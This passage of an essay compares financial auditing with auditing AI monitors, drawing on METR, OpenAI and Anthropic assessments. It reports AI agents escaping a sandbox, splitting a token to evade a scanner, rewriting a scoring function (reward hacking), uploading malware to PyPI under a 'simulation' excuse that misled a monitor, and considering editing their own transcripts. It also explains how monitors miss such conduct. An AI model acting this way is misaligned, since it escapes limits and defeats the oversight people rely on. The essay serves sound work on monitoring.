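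METR had much more access for two publications in November, both about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

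According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check that evidence and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

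An assessment of monitoring could have the same problem for a different reason. A detailed account of what a monitor misses would help outsiders judge the monitor, but it might also help a model or an attacker evade it. Overall miss rates would reveal much less than examples of successful attacks.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for this work give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and let companies request redactions. OpenAI also defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits stated. For "We monitor all traffic" to qualify, the company would have to specify which traffic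 it meant and how much of each transcript the monitor processes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. The details below come from the assessors' own announcements and from the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
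| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

METR's project could provide direct evidence of failures that OpenAI's monitors miss, because METR can see the monitoring records and sample transcripts from the run to look for failures itself. OpenAI has also worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors and has provisionally agreed to another assessment.

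Among other claims, Apollo will assess OpenAI's claim that models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. Unless Apollo searches the transcripts itself, its assessment can be only as good as the monitoring. A pipeline that caught 49% of attempts, as in the invented example, would have a 7% chance of missing all of four separate attempts, even if its misses were independent.

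Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who work on site. Transluce can request more access during the project and will publish its requests and what OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar restriction on an assessment of internal monitoring could hide the results for the newest models. However, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

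Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

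Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the project.

Conversations with employees are particularly useful for checking coverage. For example, a colleague might have known that Anthropic's logs did not cover the employee whose agents deleted jobs on its computers. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

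The pilots are also short. A monitor that passes a test in December could stop recording flags in January, as Anthropic's classifiers did for its contractors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and lists monitoring internal agents as one of three areas they should cover.

### Bounds from appeal records

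Outsiders can sometimes show that a grader has missed its target without seeing any of the items it judged. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes a way to do this for content moderation, where software removes posts and users can appeal. The paper is theoretical and reports no results from a real platform. All three authors work at Meta.

Suppose a platform removes *D* posts, and *F* of the removals are wrong. Nobody knows *F*, but the platform knows that it reversed *R* removals after successful appeals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then

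*R* ≤ *F*

If up to a share *ε* of the reversals were not real corrections, for example because the platform restored some posts as a goodwill gesture, the bound becomes

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

The platform has also set an error budget *b*, the largest share of removals that may be wrong. It has missed its target if

(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D* > *b*

In the paper's example, a platform with a 3% error budget removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. The platform has therefore missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real corrections.

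The bound holds even if people who appeal are very different from those who don't, because wrongful removals that nobody appeals make *F* larger without changing *R*. For the same reason, an outsider does not have to wait for all the appeals. In the example, the reversals would exceed 3% of removals once about 64% of the reversals were in.

The method depends on several assumptions:

1. Every reversal concerns one of the *D* removals.
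2. No removal counts twice.
3. The second reviewer saw the same evidence as the first and applied the same policy just as strictly.
4. Reversals identify real mistakes, apart from the share *ε*.
5. The platform set the error budget in advance, and it applies to this particular set of removals.

Agarwal and colleagues think that when the numbers appear to show a missed target, the most likely explanation is that the first assumption failed. Suppose the platform counted all reversals between April and June, but 20,000 of the 47,000 were for posts it had removed before April. Only 27,000 of the million removals would then have been reversed, or 2.7%, which is within the budget. The target can also appear missed if the count includes posts that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. An outsider therefore needs evidence that each reversal matches a removal in the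 right set. If the platform cannot match them, it should report that fault in its records.

Staying within the budget does not show that the removals were accurate. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3% budget, however bad the moderation is. A platform can also lower *R* by rejecting more appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to set a target beforehand, so outsiders often have no *b* to use. The European Commission reported that platforms overturned about 30% of the roughly 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years.

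A platform without a target might instead compare its number of reversals with the results of an audit of randomly chosen removals. Suppose the audit gives an upper limit on wrongful removals at 97.5% confidence. Reversals cannot exceed the true number of wrongful removals, so they can exceed the audit's limit only if that limit is too low. If the assumptions hold, this should happen at most 2.5% of the time, even on a platform with poor moderation. Reversals above the limit therefore suggest a problem with the audit or the records, and do not measure the quality of the removals.

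Agarwal and colleagues derive a similar bound for misses. If users report posts that the software left up, and the platform confirms that *C* of them broke its rules, the software missed at least *C* violations. With *T* correct removals, its sensitivity is at most

*T* / (*T* + *C*)

If the platform made a million removals and confirmed 140,000 misses, its sensitivity could not be above 87.7%, even if every removal was correct.

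This second bound could apply to monitors of AI agents, although agents do not appeal when a monitor flags them. If a company confirmed 40 cases of misconduct that its monitor had flagged, and employees then found ten more in transcripts the monitor had read but not flagged, the monitor's sensitivity to the misconduct in that traffic would be at most 80%, provided the 40 included every real case it had caught there. Cases from traffic the monitor never read would not count towards the ten, because they reflect poor coverage rather than the monitor's mistakes.

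## How far the comparison between ledgers and AI traffic holds

The formulas for precision, prevalence and sampling apply equally well to invoices and transcripts. But auditors usually have better ways than AI developers to find out which items are bad, and the two groups face different opponents.

### Checking against outside records

An auditor who doubts a sale can ask the customer to confirm it, or look for the payment in the bank's records. Someone who doubts a transcript often has nothing else to consult. AI agents leave more evidence than chatbots, because they act on other systems:

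| What the AI did | Outside record | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted files | Backups and version history | Whether the user wanted the change |
| Connected to another computer | Network logs | Whether it had permission |
| Bought something | The seller's and the bank's records | Whether the user had agreed to it |
| Reported that its code passed the tests | A fresh run of the tests | Whether the tests covered enough |
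| Answered a question about a toxin | None | Whether the user meant harm |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only on Slack. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that was supposed to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub's records prove that the agent got out of the sandbox, but they don't show whether it knowingly disobeyed, because the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results on GitHub.

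Such records are useful only if the agent cannot change them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had looked into editing their own transcripts, so a network log kept on a separate computer would be safer evidence. Similarly, a file that comes directly from the bank is safer than one the company has processed.

Intent is harder to establish than actions. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post by researchers at AISI, gives the example of an agent that writes code with a security hole after noting in its reasoning that the hole is a great opportunity to escape. Without that note, nobody could tell from the transcript whether the hole was a mistake. The post therefore separates graders that look for intentional misconduct from monitors meant to prevent a particular bad outcome. Human labels are the best available standard for the graders, while researchers can test the monitors by staging attacks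 in a simulation and checking whether the outcome occurred.

Auditors also benefit from separating a misstatement from its cause. A false sales figure is a misstatement whether it came from error or fraud, so auditors can ask the company to correct it without proving intent.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI graders on agent transcripts that people had labelled. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of good transcripts, the best graders caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats at its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. Part of the gap may exist because anyone can inspect the altered function, whereas recognising sandbagging requires judging what the agent could have done.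 But researchers typically produced the sandbagging by instructing a model to do badly and then editing out the instructions, so those transcripts may differ in other ways.

Some figures in a company's accounts have no outside record either. For example, the allowance for customers who may never pay is an estimate that no bank statement can confirm. An agent's file changes are easier to verify than this kind of estimate.

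### Harm spread over many items

A ledger entry usually has a date, an amount, an account and a short description, while a transcript can run to millions of tokens. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use to analyse the Hugging Face breach. They report that the breach left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up.

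In both fields, items that are each acceptable can add up to something unacceptable. If purchases above $10,000 need a manager's approval, an employee can split an $18,000 purchase into two invoices of $9,000, and a program that checks each invoice against the limit will pass both. One of OpenAI's models did something similar while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place.

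Auditors can find split purchases by grouping invoices by supplier and week. For AI traffic, OpenAI now has a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of the things they missed was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on one machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so an outside record of that machine would have shown no damage.

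Reading a whole run is different from adding up verdicts on its individual actions, because the chance of at least one wrong verdict grows with the number of actions. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1 good action in 1,000, and the developer investigates any run with at least one flag. If a good run has 1,000 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on that run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the grader could wrongly flag only 1 good action in 100,000.

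Harm can also be spread over separate conversations, as with the compromised accounts that Anthropic caught only by looking across many requests. A million transcripts make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare. If they came from 100,000 users with ten transcripts each, comparing only transcripts from the same user would leave 4.5 million pairs. An attacker with several accounts would defeat that grouping, just as a fraudster could defeat the grouping of ledger entries by supplier by inventing several suppliers.

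If somebody leaves a payment out of the ledger, the company's cash balance will no longer agree with the bank's, so accountants can detect the omission even though no single entry looks wrong. AI developers can similarly use token counts to check that they have logged all their traffic, but they have no equivalent total for checking how much harm it contains.

### Errors that repeat

The comparison holds well for grading errors, because automated graders in both fields tend to make the same error on every item of a kind. A program that accepts any sale with a matching shipping record will accept every sale with a forged matching record, whereas a person who reads 60 invoices may miss a fault in one because they are tired and catch the same fault in the next.

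Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity receives ten bad transcripts. If its errors are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same trick, and the grader has a 20% chance of not recognising that trick, the chance that it misses all ten is 1 in 5. The grader catches eight on average in both cases, so its sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish them.

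Repeated errors also make tests of a grader less informative. If a test has *n* bad items with *m* of each kind, statisticians estimate how many independent items it is worth as

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how alike the grader's results are within one kind of attack, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. With ten kinds of staged attack and ten examples of each, the test gives as much information as 100 independent attacks if *ρ* is 0, about 18 if *ρ* is 0.5, and ten if *ρ* is 1. Ten attacks are too few to measure sensitivity at all precisely. A developer would then learn much more from new kinds of attack than from more examples of the old ones.

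### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

A program that compares an invoice with a payment doesn't use explanations from the company's staff, but a monitor built on a language model may read the agent's explanation along with its actions, so it can repeat the agent's mistakes.

Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the incidents its searches had uncovered. Its offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions followed by a filter, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run where Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

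The actions were the same in both tests, so the monitor could recognise the attack when it did not also read the excuse. In another experiment, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call without the preceding context. These instances were much more likely than the original to interpret the result as evidence of a real system.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript could cause other misses, though. In one of the other incidents, an internal research model broke into a third party's system. The monitor flagged that run, but probably only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. It did not flag the tool calls or their results, perhaps because they showed little sign of harm on their own. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when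 the reasoning is the main clue.

A developer could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either version flags. This would have caught all three incidents, including one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. But it would cost more and raise more false alarms, and three incidents are too few to show how well it would work in general.

Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring more robust to this kind of reasoning. In the meantime, it is running an additional classifier on internal traffic, with instructions aimed at similar incidents. The classifier should help catch the same excuse if it recurs, but Anthropic wrote the instructions after seeing the incidents, so they may be less useful against a new excuse.

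METR had a similar problem when it used AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Hall and Thompson quote its warning that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review. In both cases, the reviewing model and the agent it reviewed came from the same company. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether a model can fairly audit another from its own maker. If language models generally give too much weight to the explanations they read, a model from another company might make the same mistake.

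Human auditors can be too trusting as well. A manager may explain that a missing delivery note is at another warehouse, and the auditor may accept this without checking. Examining the documents before hearing the explanation is a sensible precaution. A monitor could similarly judge the actions first, then read the reasoning, and refer the case to a person if its verdict changes.

### Adapting to the test

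A fraudster who knows that auditors examine every payment above $10,000 can keep each payment below that amount. An employee may take years to learn what the auditors look for, but the OpenAI model that split the token discovered the scanner after a single block and evaded it in the same run.

Unlike a fraudster, that model did not hide that it was getting around the scanner. It wrote this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor reading either would have had clear evidence. Anthropic also found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor, but Anthropic has no evidence that this was the aim.

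Some evidence suggests that models respond to being observed. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its answers were inconsistent, though, and a model's answers to questions may not show how it behaves during a task.

Developers can also cause adaptation by accident. If they train a model to avoid a monitor's flags, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing the flagged behavior. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

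### Random checks as a deterrent

Someone who knows exactly how a grader works can design an item that will pass, but can't prevent a random check from selecting it. Suppose auditors examine every invoice above $10,000, plus a random 1% of all invoices. If an employee submits 50 false invoices for $9,000 each, the chance that the random check selects at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The employee could reduce the chance of random selection by submitting five invoices for $90,000 each instead, but the auditors would then examine all five.

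Whether a 39% chance is enough to deter the employee depends on what they stand to lose. Suppose the auditors recognise any false invoice they select, and the employee cares only about the average outcome. If *c* is the chance of getting caught, *G* the gain from getting away with it and *L* the loss from getting caught, the fraud is not worth attempting when

*c* × *L* > (1 − *c*) × *G*

For random checks to deter someone who stands to gain $450,000, the loss from being caught would have to exceed about $690,000. Prison and the end of a career could easily amount to that. Someone misusing an AI service through a throwaway account might lose only what it takes to open another, so random checks would deter them much less.

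It is uncertain whether random checks can deter an AI agent. The agent would have to behave differently because it might be checked. Mythos 5's answers suggest that being observed can affect what a model writes, but they don't show that the possibility of a check would reduce misconduct.

Unpredictable checks are useful even if they deter nobody. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the runs it expects nobody to check and in none of the others. If the agent can tell which 5% of runs the developer will check, the developer will find no misconduct, however large the sample. If the agent cannot tell, the checked runs will have the same rate of misconduct as the rest, so the developer can use them to estimate the overall rate. Developers can keep the selection unpredictable by choosing which runs to check after they have ended.

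The random check also needs to use a different test from the one everybody already knows about. Running the same monitor again on a random 5% of transcripts would mostly repeat its errors, whereas a person could compare those transcripts with network logs. Auditors can similarly visit a warehouse unannounced and count the stock, and the PCAOB requires them to make their choice of procedures somewhat unpredictable from year to year.

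### Blocking an action before it happens

An annual audit may reveal a fraudulent payment months after the money has gone, while a company's own controls can stop the payment before it is made. An AI grader that blocks actions is therefore more like such a control than like an audit, and somebody still has to test whether it works.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run, apart from those on a list of allowed actions. After a denial, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. Three denials in a row bring up a message asking the user whether to approve the action. Anthropic tested the classifier on the three incidents and did a limited number of reruns to see how the models would react to a denial:

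| Model | Actions the classifier would have denied | What the model did after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and met another denial |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic thinks the 7% may be so low because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block.

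The classifier tends to give similar actions the same verdict, so a 66% denial rate can be more effective against a persistent agent than it may seem. If the verdicts were independent, an agent that tried five harmful actions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. But Mythos 5 made only simple changes after each denial, so its later attempts were likely to be denied too. The same tendency is a weakness when a grader misses a trick, because it is likely to miss similar attempts as well.

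A grader's mistakes are more disruptive when it can block work. Auditors can sort through 300 exceptions over several days while the company carries on working, but a false block interrupts somebody's task immediately. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking on its public services, would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens. Anthropic does not use them in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the intended work. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its safeguards for long runs conservative and has since been adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

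A grader that blocks actions also has less evidence than an auditor, because it runs before the action takes place. An auditor who examines a December sale in February can see whether the customer paid in January. When Mythos 5 was about to upload its package to PyPI, nobody could have known that 15 systems would install it.
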